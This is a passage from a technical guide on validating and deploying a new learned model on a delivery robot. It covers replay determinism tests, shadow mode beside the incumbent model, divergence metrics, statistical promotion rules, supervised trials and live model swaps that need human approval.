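A repeatable model can fail the same way every time it receives the same input. Bukhari and colleagues found a camera frame that pushed a value in one compressed model beyond the largest number its 16-bit format could hold, which crashed the program. The frame caused the same failure on every replay with that compression method, and the model's average error on other recorded frames had not revealed the problem. Such a model might even appear perfectly consistent in a replay test that compared only completed outputs.

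A planner that drives the robot at a closed glass door on all ten replays passes this check, but the fault is easier to fix because it repeats. Qin and colleagues prefer software that is "reliably" wrong to software that is "randomly" wrong, because people can then examine the error instead of dismissing it as noise.

The test also covers only identical inputs, and a moving robot's camera never captures the same image twice. A planner might pass the test yet turn left for one image of a box and right for another that is 1% brighter. Engineers can look for this by replaying the recording with small changes in brightness or camera angle and counting the decisions that change. Some of those changes are correct, since moving a box 5 cm may make the other side the better choice. No recording covers every situation, so engineers still have to test the candidate on live images from the building.

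## Running the candidate silently beside the incumbent

Recordings contain only what the robot has already encountered, so the next gate is to run the candidate on live images while the incumbent keeps driving. In shadow mode, the candidate receives the same sensor data and computes its own commands, but these go to a log instead of the motors. The operator can then find mistakes in the log, such as commands that would have driven the robot at a glass door.

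The carmaker Tesla has used the method in customers' cars for years. In a letter quoted by the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla describes running features in the background "without actuating vehicle controls" and comparing their output with what drivers do and with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) reported that the network monitors driving both when Autopilot is on and when it is off, so a car driven by a person can produce shadow data too. The delivery robot has no driver, so its candidate model is compared mainly with the incumbent.

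### Setting up the silent copy

For the delivery robot, the set-up has five steps:

1. Copy each camera image and wheel reading to both models, with the time at which the sensor took it.
2. Send the candidate's commands to a log and block every route from the candidate to the wheels.
3. Give the candidate its own share of the computer.
4. Pair the two models' outputs by the timestamp of the image they came from.
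5. Calculate the divergence for each pair and save the sensor data around large differences.

The web guide *Shadow Mode / Dual-Stack Implementation for Progressive AI Deployment* shows how to run the candidate beside the incumbent using named message channels in ROS. Both models read the same sensor channels. The incumbent publishes its speed commands on one channel and the candidate on another, and a small program called an arbitrator forwards only the incumbent's commands to the motors. The candidate runs in a container, an isolated environment, without access to the motor controller's port.

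The container in the guide's example still shares a network with the robot's other programs. If someone mistypes a channel name, the candidate could publish directly to the motor channel, and the motor driver might execute the command. ROS 2 has access controls that can block this. An engineer should also test the block by lifting the wheels off the floor, having the incumbent command zero speed and the candidate command 0.5 m/s, and checking that the wheels stay still.

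Some planners take their own previous command as an input. In shadow mode, the robot doesn't carry out the candidate's commands, so the operator has to give the candidate the last command the robot did carry out. Otherwise the candidate might plan as if the robot were moving at 0.6 m/s when it is moving at 1.4 m/s.

The candidate must not slow the incumbent down. The guide's example gives the incumbent four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and the candidate two cores and 4 GB. These limits don't cover every resource the two models share, and Swami and Chougule's timings showed that heavy memory use by other programs can delay a model on the GPU. The operator should therefore time the incumbent with and without the candidate running, and let the candidate skip cycles when the computer is busy. The operator should count skipped cycles as missing data rather than as agreement between the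 models.

Pairing commands by timestamp is easy to get wrong. The guide's sample program compares the latest command from each model without checking that both came from the same image. If the candidate finishes one cycle later than the incumbent while the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s², two identical planners would appear to differ by 0.15 m/s. The basic ROS velocity message has no timestamp, so the robot should use the version that does.

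The operator can first run a second copy of the incumbent in the candidate's place to measure how much divergence the set-up itself creates. Any difference between the two copies is due to pairing, timing or rounding, and the limit on divergence has to be higher than that difference.

### What to record

An uncompressed camera stream of 640 × 480 pixels at ten frames per second fills about 265 GB in an eight-hour shift, and most of the images show an empty corridor. Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026), in *From Big Data to Fast Data*, note that driving data contains far too many common scenes and few rare or dangerous ones, and they propose that the vehicle itself should decide what to record. They list shadow mode among the methods that trigger recording when behaviour deviates from what was expected. For the delivery robot, saving the ten seconds before each disagreement and the five seconds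 after takes about 140 MB per event.

Tesla wrote more than 200 such triggers for its shadow mode to detect inaccurate predictions, such as errors in another car's position or speed, according to *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024). The newsletter Dynamically Typed puts the number at 221. The saved scenes become training data, and the retrained network goes back into shadow mode. Much of the value to Tesla is therefore in finding new examples, a different purpose from deciding whether a finished candidate may drive.

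Recording only the moments when the candidate and incumbent disagree misses the errors they share. If both overlook the same glass door, for example, the robot saves nothing. The robot should also save a random sample of ordinary driving, along with every protective stop, bump and press of the emergency button, whether or not the models disagreed.

An operator could instead record everything and run the candidate overnight on a spare computer. The candidate's output never affects its input in shadow mode, so a candidate that has passed the determinism gate should produce the same commands overnight as it would have live. Overnight replay suits a robot whose computer has no room for two models, although such a robot can't do the live swap either. The replay won't show which outputs would have been late on the busy robot.

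### Measuring divergence

For a detector, the comparison begins by matching objects. The operator might treat two objects as the same if they have the same type and their centres lie within 50 cm of each other. If the incumbent reports $I$ objects, the candidate reports $C$, and $M$ of them match, then

$$\text{missed} = \frac{I - M}{I}, \qquad \text{extra} = \frac{C - M}{C}$$

Suppose that over a shift the incumbent reports 10,000 objects, the candidate reports 10,300, and 9,800 match. The candidate has missed 200 of the incumbent's objects (2%), and 500 of its own (4.9%) are additions. Some of the misses may be the incumbent's errors, such as a reflection reported as a person.

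The totals also give a chair 8 m away the same weight as a person 1 m ahead. It helps to report the rates by object type and distance, and to note how long each gap lasts. Losing a person for one cycle will rarely change what the robot does, but at 1.5 m/s the robot travels 1.5 m during a ten-cycle loss.

A planner needs other measures:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
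| Average path distance | Mean distance between the two planned positions at the same moments | A short, sharp difference |
| Final path distance | Distance between the two end points | Paths that separate around a box and meet again |
| Largest gap between paths | Greatest distance from a point on one path to the nearest point on the other | Different timing along the same path |
| Speed difference | Candidate's speed minus the incumbent's | Different directions at the same speed |
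| Stop disagreement | Cycles in which only one model signals stop | A needed stop that both models miss |

If the planned positions are $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for the incumbent and $q_1, \dots, q_K$ for the candidate, the average path distance is

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert p_k - q_k \rVert$$

The delivery robot's planner outputs only a speed and a rate of turn, so the software has to work out a path by assuming that the robot holds each command for a fixed time, such as two seconds. If both models command 1.0 m/s but one commands no turn and the other a turn of 0.2 radians per second, their paths end 40 cm apart, which can be enough to change which side of a box the robot passes.

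An average over the whole shift is almost useless for safety. If the candidate fails to stop for one second, outputting 1.2 m/s where the incumbent outputs zero, the average speed difference over 288,000 cycles rises by only 0.00004 m/s. Limits should therefore apply to individual events, where an event is a run of consecutive cycles in which the two models' outputs differ.

The guide sorts disagreements into five severity levels. The middle level begins at a sideways difference of 1 m or a speed difference of 5 m/s, which might suit a car. The delivery robot never exceeds 1.5 m/s, so it would never trigger the speed test, and a sideways difference of 1 m could send it into an office wall. Limits of 10 cm and 0.2 m/s would be a more reasonable starting point. The highest level covers cases where one model's plan leads to a collision and the other's doesn't. In the sample code, two matching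 plans that both lead to a collision get the lowest level, because the code checks only for differences. A separate collision check on each plan would correct this.

### Deciding which model was wrong

Every divergence measure uses the incumbent as the reference, but developers usually train a candidate because the incumbent makes mistakes. A candidate that correctly stops for glass doors will disagree with an incumbent that doesn't. An operator who rejected every candidate that disagreed would keep the incumbent's faults.

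Human drivers are an imperfect reference too. The guide gives the example of a car whose network detects a red light while the driver keeps driving. The network may have misread the light, or the driver may have run it.

Later sensor data can often show which model was right. If only the candidate reports a person, and two seconds later the laser scanner detects a pair of legs in that spot, the candidate was right. People or programs that label a saved scene afterwards also have more time and information than the robot had. Dynamically Typed describes Tesla's offline labelling as a combination of human annotators, radar data and very large networks too slow to run in a car.

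The outcome is a less reliable guide for judging a planner. Suppose the incumbent drives towards a person at 1.2 m/s, the candidate signals stop, and the person steps aside at the last moment. The robot delivers its parcel, but the candidate made the better decision. Reviewers should compare each command with the distance available for stopping. With the reaction time and braking rate used for the stop tests, the robot can stop within 0.5 m only from speeds up to about 0.96 m/s. Commanding a higher speed with a person 0.5 m ahead is a serious failure, even if nobody gets hurt.

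An engineer who has spent months on the candidate may excuse its errors during review, so the review software can hide which model produced each output by labeling the two A and B in random order. Two people can judge each serious case independently, and a case they can't settle should count against the candidate.

Suppose reviewers examine 60 independent cases where the models disagreed about whether to stop, and find the candidate right in 42 and the incumbent right in 18. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The candidate is probably better overall, but if 17 of its 18 errors were needless stops and the other was a failure to see a person, that failure matters more than the 42 cases it got right. A promotion rule therefore needs a limit on serious failures as well as a comparison of totals.

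### A promotion rule

Before the shadow run begins, the operator of the delivery robot could write down these conditions:

- The candidate has no serious failure in a fixed number of independent encounters with people.
- It reaches a minimum number of encounters in each important condition, such as dim light, low sun and a crowded corridor.
- Reviewers find it right at least as often as the incumbent when the two disagree about stopping.
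- It signals no more false stops per hour than the incumbent.
- It produces no late outputs, and the incumbent's own timing stays within its limit while both run.

The $3/n$ limit from the stop tests also sets the number in the first condition. It comes from a short calculation. If the candidate fails in a fraction $p$ of encounters, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

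$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Operators can overestimate $n$ by counting every control cycle. A person who walks past the robot for five seconds appears in 50 nearly identical images, which count as one encounter because near-copies don't count separately, as in the stop tests. An eight-hour shift has 288,000 control cycles, and counting them all would make a shift without a serious failure seem to prove a serious failure rate below 1 in 96,000.

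If the robot meets people 200 times in a shift, $n$ is at most 200 and the bound is 1.5%. To show that the candidate fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, the operator needs 30,000 encounters without a failure, or 150 shifts. Twenty robots running the same candidate in shadow mode would reach that number in eight shifts. This is a good reason to use the whole fleet, and the incumbent still drives every robot.

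Even 200 encounters may overstate the evidence, because the robot meets the same office workers again and again. Suppose it meets 40 people five times each. If two encounters with the same person have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 in their outcomes, a standard correction for groups of size $m$ gives

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{200}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} \approx 67$$

The bound then rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. Nobody knows the true correlation in advance, and the operator can't estimate a correction from a run with no failures. The operator can at least count distinct people, places and days as well as encounters.

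A passing rule this strict also rejects good candidates. A candidate with a true failure rate of one in 30,000 encounters has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. The operator can allow one failure if the plan specifies it beforehand, but the 95% bound then rises to about $4.7/n$, so the same claim requires 47,000 encounters. Allowing one failure is more suitable for events like scraping a wall than for collisions with a person, where it would be hard to defend.

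Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard prepared for European regulators, reports more than 793,000 miles of testing in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system's performance. By the same 3/n rule, this supports a rate below about one such collision per 264,000 miles. The software was driving during these tests, so they were not shadow mode. An attentive driver could intervene, so the figure doesn't show how often the system would have crashed on its own.

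### Looking at the results too often

Restarting the count after a failure makes it more likely that a candidate that fails too often will pass. A candidate that fails in 1.5% of encounters has about a 5% chance of getting through 200 without a failure, which is the risk the 95% bound accepts. If the operator allows ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 40%.

The same thing happens when developers submit ten slightly different candidates, each with a failure rate of 1.5%. Each repaired version should get a fresh test, but the operator should plan for the number of attempts. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten attempts, each attempt can have a risk of only 0.5%. The 3 in the formula then becomes about 5.3, so each attempt needs roughly 350 encounters instead of 200.

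If the operator tests every evening whether the candidate is significantly better than the incumbent and promotes it after the first positive result, ten evenly spaced tests raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 19%. Statistical methods can correct for repeated testing, but setting one date for the decision is simpler. Looking at the results earlier doesn't add to this risk if the candidate can only be rejected before that date, so engineers should still read the serious cases every day.

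### Rare conditions and new buildings

A run of 30,000 encounters can still include very few in a particular condition. Suppose low sun shines along the main corridor for 20 minutes on each of five days. At 25 encounters an hour, the candidate is tested in low sun about 42 times. The overall bound is 1 in 10,000, but the bound for low sun alone is about 1 in 14.

Some conditions won't occur during the shadow run. An event that happens on average once in 50 shifts has about an 82% chance of not occurring in ten shifts. Waiting for it is slow, so the operator can stage it instead, by holding a fire drill or wetting a floor, while the incumbent or a person with a remote control drives the robot. Staged encounters should fill the gaps in the list of conditions but be counted separately, because people who know about a test may behave differently than they normally would.

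Shadow mode gives both models the same images, so it avoids a bias that affects most comparisons on the road. Tesla states that its fleet-wide figures don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or scene complexity, all of which may influence when drivers switch on its driver-assistance system. If they switch it on mainly in easy conditions, it will look safer than it is.

In shadow mode, all the images come from one building, so the results may not hold in another. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving policy trained in one simulated town. The original version completed 57% of test routes there without a collision or intervention, but only between 0 and 10% in four other towns. This is an extreme case because the policy was trained in only one town. Still, the delivery robot should have a new shadow run if it moves to a hospital with beds in the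 corridors. A new carpet in the same office probably calls for a shorter run.

### The candidate never meets its own consequences

The incumbent determines the robot's position in every encounter, however many there are, so the candidate's mistakes don't affect its later inputs.

Suppose the candidate always turns slightly too far to the right, by 0.02 radians per second. In shadow mode, the log shows a tiny difference in every cycle, well below any sensible limit. If the candidate were driving at 1.5 m/s and never corrected itself, the robot would drift sideways by

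$$\frac{1}{2} \times 1.5 \times 0.02 \times t^2 = 0.015\,t^2 \text{ metres}$$

With 70 cm of free space on each side, it would reach the wall in just under seven seconds. A better candidate with the same small error would steer back once it was off-centre. You can't tell the two apart from the shadow log, because the incumbent keeps the robot in the middle of the corridor and neither candidate ever gets an image from beside the wall.

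A candidate can even look good if it has learned only to output the robot's current speed, which planners usually receive as an input. When the incumbent brakes for a person, the robot slows down, and the candidate's command falls too, one cycle late. At a braking rate of 1.5 m/s², the two commands differ by only 0.15 m/s. If this candidate took control of the wheels at 1.5 m/s, it would keep commanding 1.5 m/s and never start to brake.

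Research on imitation learning, which trains a model to copy an expert, has a precise form of this problem. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the expected cost of a copied policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert would have reached. An error at step $t$ may take it somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it does everything wrong from there to the last step, $T$. Adding up the possible losses gives

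$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

A model with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 has an expected 0.06 wrong cycles in a one-minute drive of 600 cycles if an evaluator keeps returning it to the expert's path. Without those corrections, the worst case is about 18. Doubling the drive to two minutes doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

The worst case assumes that the candidate never recovers. If it always gets back on course within ten cycles, each error adds at most ten to the total, and the total for one minute is about 0.6. So the promotion decision depends heavily on how well the candidate recovers, which a shadow run barely measures.

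The log can also overstate how much the two models differ. If the candidate is more inclined to slow down early for people, its output will differ from the incumbent's for the whole approach, because the robot never slows down early. The log may then show 30 differing cycles for a single, sensible decision.

### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Several studies have tested driving models both in open loop, on recordings, and in closed loop, with the model in control. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error on recordings could differ dramatically when they drove. The average error can be the same whether a model makes many harmless errors or a few at the worst moments.

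*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) improves on earlier open-loop scoring. It scores planners on real recordings and on generated images of each scene from nearby positions, headings and speeds, giving more weight to those closest to where the planner would have gone. These scores had an $R^2$ of 0.8 with scores from closed-loop simulation, compared with 0.7 for the best earlier open-loop method. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for.) Open-loop scores are therefore useful for ranking planners. But they were compared with simulation, not real driving, and a good correlation across many planners doesn't guarantee that a particular candidate can recover beside a wall.

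In a recent example, Huang and colleagues fed recorded camera frames to a policy for a full-size electric van and noted its output speed before letting it drive. In the stop-sign scenario, the policy output 32.4 km/h on clear frames and 30.0 km/h on frames with a hazard. Taken literally, these outputs mean the van would barely slow for a pedestrian. When the same policy drove the van under a speed cap of 15 km/h, it completed the stop-sign task in 15 of 20 trials, and a safety driver had to intervene in four.

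The recorded frames thus made the policy look worse than it was. The test used single frames and assumed a straight route, and Huang and colleagues present it as a check that the policy responds at all. They didn't report the same replay for the second policy they tried in the van, which succeeded in only two of 20 stop-sign trials, so it is unknown whether the replay would have ranked the two policies correctly.

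The same project also ran two scoring programs in shadow mode, rather than a candidate driver. Both had scored the policy's behaviour during training, one by comparing images with short descriptions and the other by reasoning about hazards. On the road, they scored the live images without affecting the van. Huang and colleagues used them "purely as a diagnostic tool", to see whether the scores fell when a hazard appeared, and not as a test that a model had to pass before it could drive. In the episode they describe, the score that included hazard reasoning turned negative for a pedestrian at the crosswalk, while the simpler score stayed flat. This difference helps to explain why one training method worked better.

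### Why perception suffers less

A detector doesn't move the robot directly. If the candidate misses a person in one image while in shadow mode, the miss doesn't affect the next image, which would usually have been similar even if the candidate had been in control. The miss rate measured in shadow mode is therefore a fair estimate of the miss rate in service, as long as the robot goes to roughly the same places.

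A shadow run only approximates how the candidate will behave once it controls the robot. A detector that flickers between "person" and "clear" could make the planner alternately brake and accelerate, which would shake the camera and blur its images in ways the shadow run never recorded. Because the delivery robot's new detector and planner ship as one candidate, either could cause a disagreement between the old and new planners. An engineer can rerun the new planner on the old detector's output, and if the disagreement disappears, the new detector is probably the cause.

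In 2025, comma.ai used shadow mode in its driver-assistance software, openpilot, for a task closer to perception than planning. A car takes a moment to respond to a steering command, and the delay varies between car models and even between two cars of the same model. In the release *openpilot 0.9.9*, a new program estimated this delay while the car was driving, but the rest of the software ignored its estimates. After checking the data that came back, comma.ai made the software use the live estimates in the next release, *openpilot 0.10*.

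Of the three cases, this is the clearest model for the delivery robot, because a silent run led to a decision to use its output. The estimate describes a physical property of the car, and engineers can check it against the recorded response to each steering command. As evidence, comma.ai shows that the estimates settle to steady values on different cars. A steady value could still be wrong by a constant amount, and neither release note gives an error figure or a pass mark. The feedback problem also returns once the values go live, because a different delay setting changes the steering the program learns from. The company said it expected more accurate steering on some cars, a modest claim and probably the right one at that stage.

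### Letting the candidate drive safely

Engineers have to let a planner drive to find out how it recovers, and simulation is the safest place to start. They can rebuild a scene from the shadow log, including the corridor and the people in it, and give the candidate control from the moment its plan differed from the incumbent's. If the candidate planned to pass a box on the left, the simulator shows where that would have led. They can also start the simulated robot 30 cm off-centre, or pointing slightly towards the wall, and check whether the candidate steers it back.

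Simulations built from logs can replay people's recorded movements even when the candidate moves differently from the robot in the log. If a person walked left because the robot went right, the simulated person will still walk left when the candidate goes left, and the two will collide. Avoiding this requires a model of how people react, which may be wrong. Generated images can also differ from real ones. For the delivery robot, simulation is strong evidence about walls and boxes but weaker evidence about a crowd at a lift door.

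Developers can also use simulation to train a model to correct deviations from the intended path. Until openpilot 0.10, comma.ai's driving model predicted the path a human would be following, which might start away from the car's actual position, and separate software calculated how to reach that path. The newer model learns a path that starts where the car is and returns to the centre of the lane. The release also improved detection of a stopped car ahead, and for this change the company supplemented its measurements on real driving with 25 simulated approaches at various speeds.

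After simulation, the candidate can drive the real robot for short periods under supervision. The van trials by Huang and colleagues show how to limit the danger:

- A trained driver sat ready to take over, and the software released control as soon as the driver did.
- The speed limit was 15 km/h.
- The safety layer limited how quickly the steering could change and how far the van could stray from the centre of its lane.
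- The van braked if the policy produced an invalid number, the camera stopped sending images or the van left a permitted area.

Huang and colleagues ran each policy 20 times on each of three tasks. They recorded each trial as a success, an intervention by the safety driver, or stagnation, where the van stayed safe but didn't finish in time. The better policy succeeded in 18, 16 and 15 trials, and the other in 14, 5 and 2. They note that the difference between 18 and 14 is within the noise for samples of this size. The gaps in the other two tasks are too large to be noise.

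The tasks matter as much as the counts. In simulation, the better policy completed only 27% of routes because they were long and full of traffic, whereas the van faced one slow, isolated task at a time. An operator could be similarly misled by testing the delivery robot's candidate in an empty corridor at the weekend and taking the result as evidence of how it will perform on a busy Monday morning.

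For the delivery robot, a person could walk beside it with a wireless stop button while the candidate drives at no more than 0.5 m/s, first in an empty corridor and later among colleagues who know about the trial. This needs a person's approval because the candidate now moves the robot. Sixty independent trips without an intervention would put the 95% upper bound on the intervention rate at 5% per trip. That is weak evidence compared with 30,000 silent encounters, but the trips can show how the candidate recovers while it is driving, which the silent encounters can't. The operator should therefore choose routes that force it to recover, such as a narrow doorway approached at an angle, and a supervisor who will give it time to attempt the recovery before intervening.

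Ullrich and colleagues note that moving from silent testing to real operation needs a safety argument, and that Tesla had given no further information about its own, so nobody outside the company can say how it weighs these kinds of evidence. An operator with one building and a few robots can write this argument in a page or two, listing the encounters, the conditions, the judged disagreements and the supervised trips. The person who approves the candidate can then read it before the candidate takes control.

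## Swapping models between control cycles and withdrawing approval

Once the candidate has passed the other gates, the delivery robot's controller still has to switch from calling the incumbent's code to calling the candidate's. Restarting the robot would do this, but it would also switch off the wheel controller and the watchdog, and the robot might have to work out its position again. A live swap replaces the model while everything else keeps running. The robot can be stationary during the swap, and most wheeled robots should be.

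### The swap in seven steps

1. Load the candidate into memory beside the incumbent, and warm it up by running it on a few recorded images.
2. Verify its hash again by comparing the digest of the loaded files with the signed manifest.
3. Let the current control cycle finish and send its command.
4. Withdraw the incumbent's approval, so that the controller stops forwarding motion commands from any model.
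5. Change the active-model pointer to the candidate in one indivisible step.
6. Hold a safe state. The delivery robot brakes gently and stands still with its motors powered.
7. Resume only when a person approves the candidate on this robot.

The pointer is the memory address of the model that the controller calls in each cycle. A modern processor can write one address atomically, meaning that no other program can read a half-written address. The address should lead to the whole release, because if the controller changed the weights and the normalisation constants separately, one cycle could run the new weights with the old constants.

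The incumbent keeps controlling the robot during the first two steps, so they can take minutes. The next three steps fit in the gap between two control cycles. After that, a small hold program supplies the commands. It belongs to the robot rather than to either model, and it stays the same in every swap.

The second hash check catches any change to the file since the signature gate, which may have been weeks earlier. The loader should read the file once, check the hash of those bytes and build the model from them, because a separate hash of the file on disk may cover different bytes from the ones loaded. Step 2 then confirms that this is the version the approver read about.

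Most exchanges of neighbouring steps cause trouble:

| Order after the exchange | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Verify the hash, then load | Somebody replaces the file after the check, and the controller loads the replacement |
| Finish the cycle, then verify the hash | Checking a 500 MiB model holds up the controller for about sixteen cycles |
| Withdraw approval, then finish the cycle | The controller blocks a command that is half sent, such as a new speed without its turn rate |
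| Change the pointer, then withdraw approval | The candidate moves the robot for a cycle on the incumbent's approval |
| Hold, then change the pointer | Nothing, if the robot can stand still |
| Approve, then hold | The candidate takes over at 1.4 m/s, with whatever jump in speed its first command brings |

Exchanging steps that are further apart tends to cause more obvious failures. If the controller changes the pointer before loading the candidate, it has no model to call. If the robot stores approval as a single yes or no and a person approves the candidate before step 4, that step cancels the new approval along with the old one.

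Braking from 1.5 m/s at a gentle 0.5 m/s² takes three seconds and 2.25 m, so it is easier to park the robot before swapping the models.

### Replacing code inside a running loop

Engineers have made this kind of swap in a much faster control loop than the delivery robot needs. In *LITHE*, Lim and Clites (2026) replaced a robot arm's control code inside a loop that runs 1,000 times a second. They used a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small general-purpose computer, with an expansion board for the motors, at a total cost of $250. The computer ran ordinary Linux, without the patch that engineers often add for real-time work.

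The computer's processor has four cores, and LITHE gives each a separate job. One runs the control loop, another runs high-level Python programs, the third communicates with the motors, and the fourth does the operating system's housekeeping. A swap then works like this:

1. A loader on the housekeeping core reads the new code from disk, links it and sets a "ready" flag.
2. The control core looks at the flag at the end of each cycle.
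3. If the flag is set, the control core changes a pointer, which takes one processor instruction.
4. The loader removes the old code from memory.

Disk reads and memory allocation can take an unpredictable amount of time, so the control core never does them. Lim and Clites tested this separation by running demanding programs on the Python core for five minutes, or 300,000 cycles. Sending a command never took more than 98.3 microseconds of the 1,000 available, and no cycle started more than 3.11 microseconds off schedule.

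In a separate trial, a language model on another computer wrote three new controllers for a one-joint arm. LITHE compiled each one in about 2.5 seconds and swapped it in without missing a deadline. The slowest command took 57.6 microseconds. The arm's root-mean-square tracking error fell from 71.7 degrees with the original, deliberately poor controller to 43.0 degrees just after the last swap and 18.9 degrees later.

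The trial is good evidence that a pointer change need not delay a fast loop, but weaker evidence about swapping a learned model, because it covered three small programs and a single joint. A perception model of several hundred megabytes would compete with the current model for memory while loading, so the delivery robot's operator should time the current model during step 1.

Lim and Clites did not require anyone to approve the generated code before it moved the arm, and LITHE can't guarantee that a new controller is stable. They advise strict hardware limits on torque and speed where the theory is missing, and a hardware watchdog in case Linux fails.

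Many low-level controllers have only one small processor and no operating system, so an update has to share it with the control tasks. El Yaacoub, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Scheduling Dynamic Software Updates in Mobile Robots*, fit the update into moments when the processor would otherwise be idle. Their method, NeRTA, allows an update only if

$$C_{\text{update}} \le \min_i r_i - t$$

where $C_{\text{update}}$ is the longest time the update can take, $t$ is the time now, and $r_i$ is the earliest time at which task $i$ can start again. Every control task then runs exactly when it would have run without the update.

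On a drone autopilot called Hackflight, with the motors spinning but the propellers removed, the median gap between control cycles was 0.8 milliseconds and the longest was just under 3. El Yaacoub and colleagues estimated that changing one calculation would take 0.0005 milliseconds, while removing a whole controller would take 5.05 because the removal shifts so much other code. These estimates assume a fast type of memory, but the drone's flash memory takes about 43 milliseconds to rewrite one 2-kilobyte page.

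To make room for larger updates, El Yaacoub and colleagues slowed the control loop when the drone was flying slowly and let the radio receiver wait. The longest gap grew from 2.9 to 7.4 milliseconds. In simulation, the drone with the variable control rate could recover from a sideways force of 23 newtons, compared with 24 at the full rate. They used a task of known length in place of a real update, which is reasonable for a study of timing but can't show how a drone flies after an update.

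The delivery robot has to keep the work in the gap small too. If perception and planning take 70 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond cycle, the remaining 30 are far too few to read a 500 MiB model from disk but plenty to change a pointer. El Yaacoub and colleagues also replace code and stored state together, because new code may misread state that the old code left behind.

OpenVINO's *Runtime*, the documentation for a program that runs trained policies on robots, shows why finishing a cycle and holding a safe state need separate steps. A stop takes effect only after the current tick finishes and sends its action, so the robot never receives half a command. If that tick is waiting for a slow model, the stop is delayed too, so it can't serve as an emergency stop.

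After a stop, OpenVINO keeps the robot and cameras connected so the loop can start again. Disconnecting is a separate, final action. Staying connected suits a swap, but ending the stream of commands doesn't necessarily stop the wheels. If the last command was 1.2 m/s, the delivery robot may continue at that speed until its watchdog reacts, so the hold program must command the braking.

### Swapping between whole tasks

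An operator can avoid many of these difficulties by changing models only between deliveries. FastCrest's *policy versioning* describes a server that keeps two robot policies in memory and assigns each episode (one attempt at a task) to one of them. The server chooses the policy by hashing the episode's identifier, so every request in an episode goes to the same policy.

Some policies plan a short sequence of actions at a time and start each sequence from the end of the previous one. A policy that continues from another policy's sequence may produce actions unlike any in its training data. If a program leaves out the episode identifier, the server chooses a policy again for each request, so control can switch between policies in the middle of a task. The server logs a warning about this only once.

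FastCrest lets two models together use at most 70% of the graphics processor's memory, so two 8 GB models won't start on a 16 GB card.

The delivery robot should normally swap models at its charging dock, where it has no parcel and no half-finished manoeuvre. The operator can still use the seven steps there. If the current model is found to miss glass doors, the robot should stop at once instead of finishing its task, whether or not a replacement is ready.

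Swapping models during a task makes more sense for robots whose tasks last for hours. El Yaacoub and colleagues give the example of a fixed-wing drone on a search-and-rescue flight. For an ordinary update, the drone has to fly to a landing place, reboot and take off again, which uses energy and interrupts the search.

### How an indivisible swap can still disturb motion

Changing the pointer in one step prevents a half-finished change in the controller's memory, but the new model's first command may still differ from the old model's last one.

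A swap can cause trouble when the candidate lacks the current model's memory. The current model may have seen a person step behind a pillar two seconds ago, while a candidate with an empty memory plans for a clear corridor. The simplest remedy is to run the candidate in shadow mode until the swap, so that it has seen the person too. Lim and Clites keep this kind of state in shared memory, outside the code that LITHE replaces. If a new controller needs a value that the old one never stored, it can compute a starting value from a short history of recent data.

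Copying a value can also be wrong. Suppose a planner sets the turn rate $\omega$ from the robot's distance $e$ from the centre of the corridor and a running total $I$ of past distances:

$$\omega = K_p\,e + K_i\,I$$

One wheel is worn, so the robot needs a constant turn of 0.05 radians per second to drive straight, and the incumbent has built up that correction in $I$. If $I$ restarts at zero, the robot veers to one side. If the candidate inherits $I$ but has a $K_i$ twice as large, the correction doubles and the robot veers to the other. Control engineers avoid both faults with bumpless transfer, which chooses the starting total so that the first new command equals the last old one:

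$$I_{\text{new}} = \frac{\omega_{\text{old}} - K_p\,e}{K_i}$$

The gains here are those of the candidate. A neural network seldom has a single number that an engineer can set this way, which is another reason to prefer a warm start in shadow mode.

Commands queued before a swap can still move the robot afterward. If the incumbent plans two seconds ahead, they can drive the robot 3 m, so the controller has to empty the queue in step 4. Even a controller without a queue may have one old command on its way. LITHE computes each command one cycle before sending it, so the first command after a swap still comes from the old code. At 1,000 cycles a second, that command applies for a millisecond, but a delivery robot with the same design would follow an unapproved model for 100 milliseconds if each cycle took that long. If every command carries the hash of the model that produced it, the controller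 can discard any from the old model.

Swapping models while the robot is standing still avoids the jump in speed. A robot that has to keep moving needs a limit on how much its speed can change per cycle. With a limit of 0.1 m/s, a drop from 1.4 to 0.6 m/s takes eight cycles, and the robot travels roughly 30 cm further than it would have at 0.6 m/s. That is dangerous if the candidate model commanded 0.6 m/s because a person was ahead, so hard braking should be exempt from the limit.

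Some engineers would blend the two models' commands for a second instead. This works when both models plan the same route, but fails when they would pass a box on opposite sides.

### Two stable controllers can make an unstable robot

Switching can go wrong even if each controller works well alone. Suppose two numbers, $x$ and $y$, describe how far a robot is from the motion it should have, and each controller changes them at a rate given by its own matrix:

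$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 10\\ -100 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 100\\ -10 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

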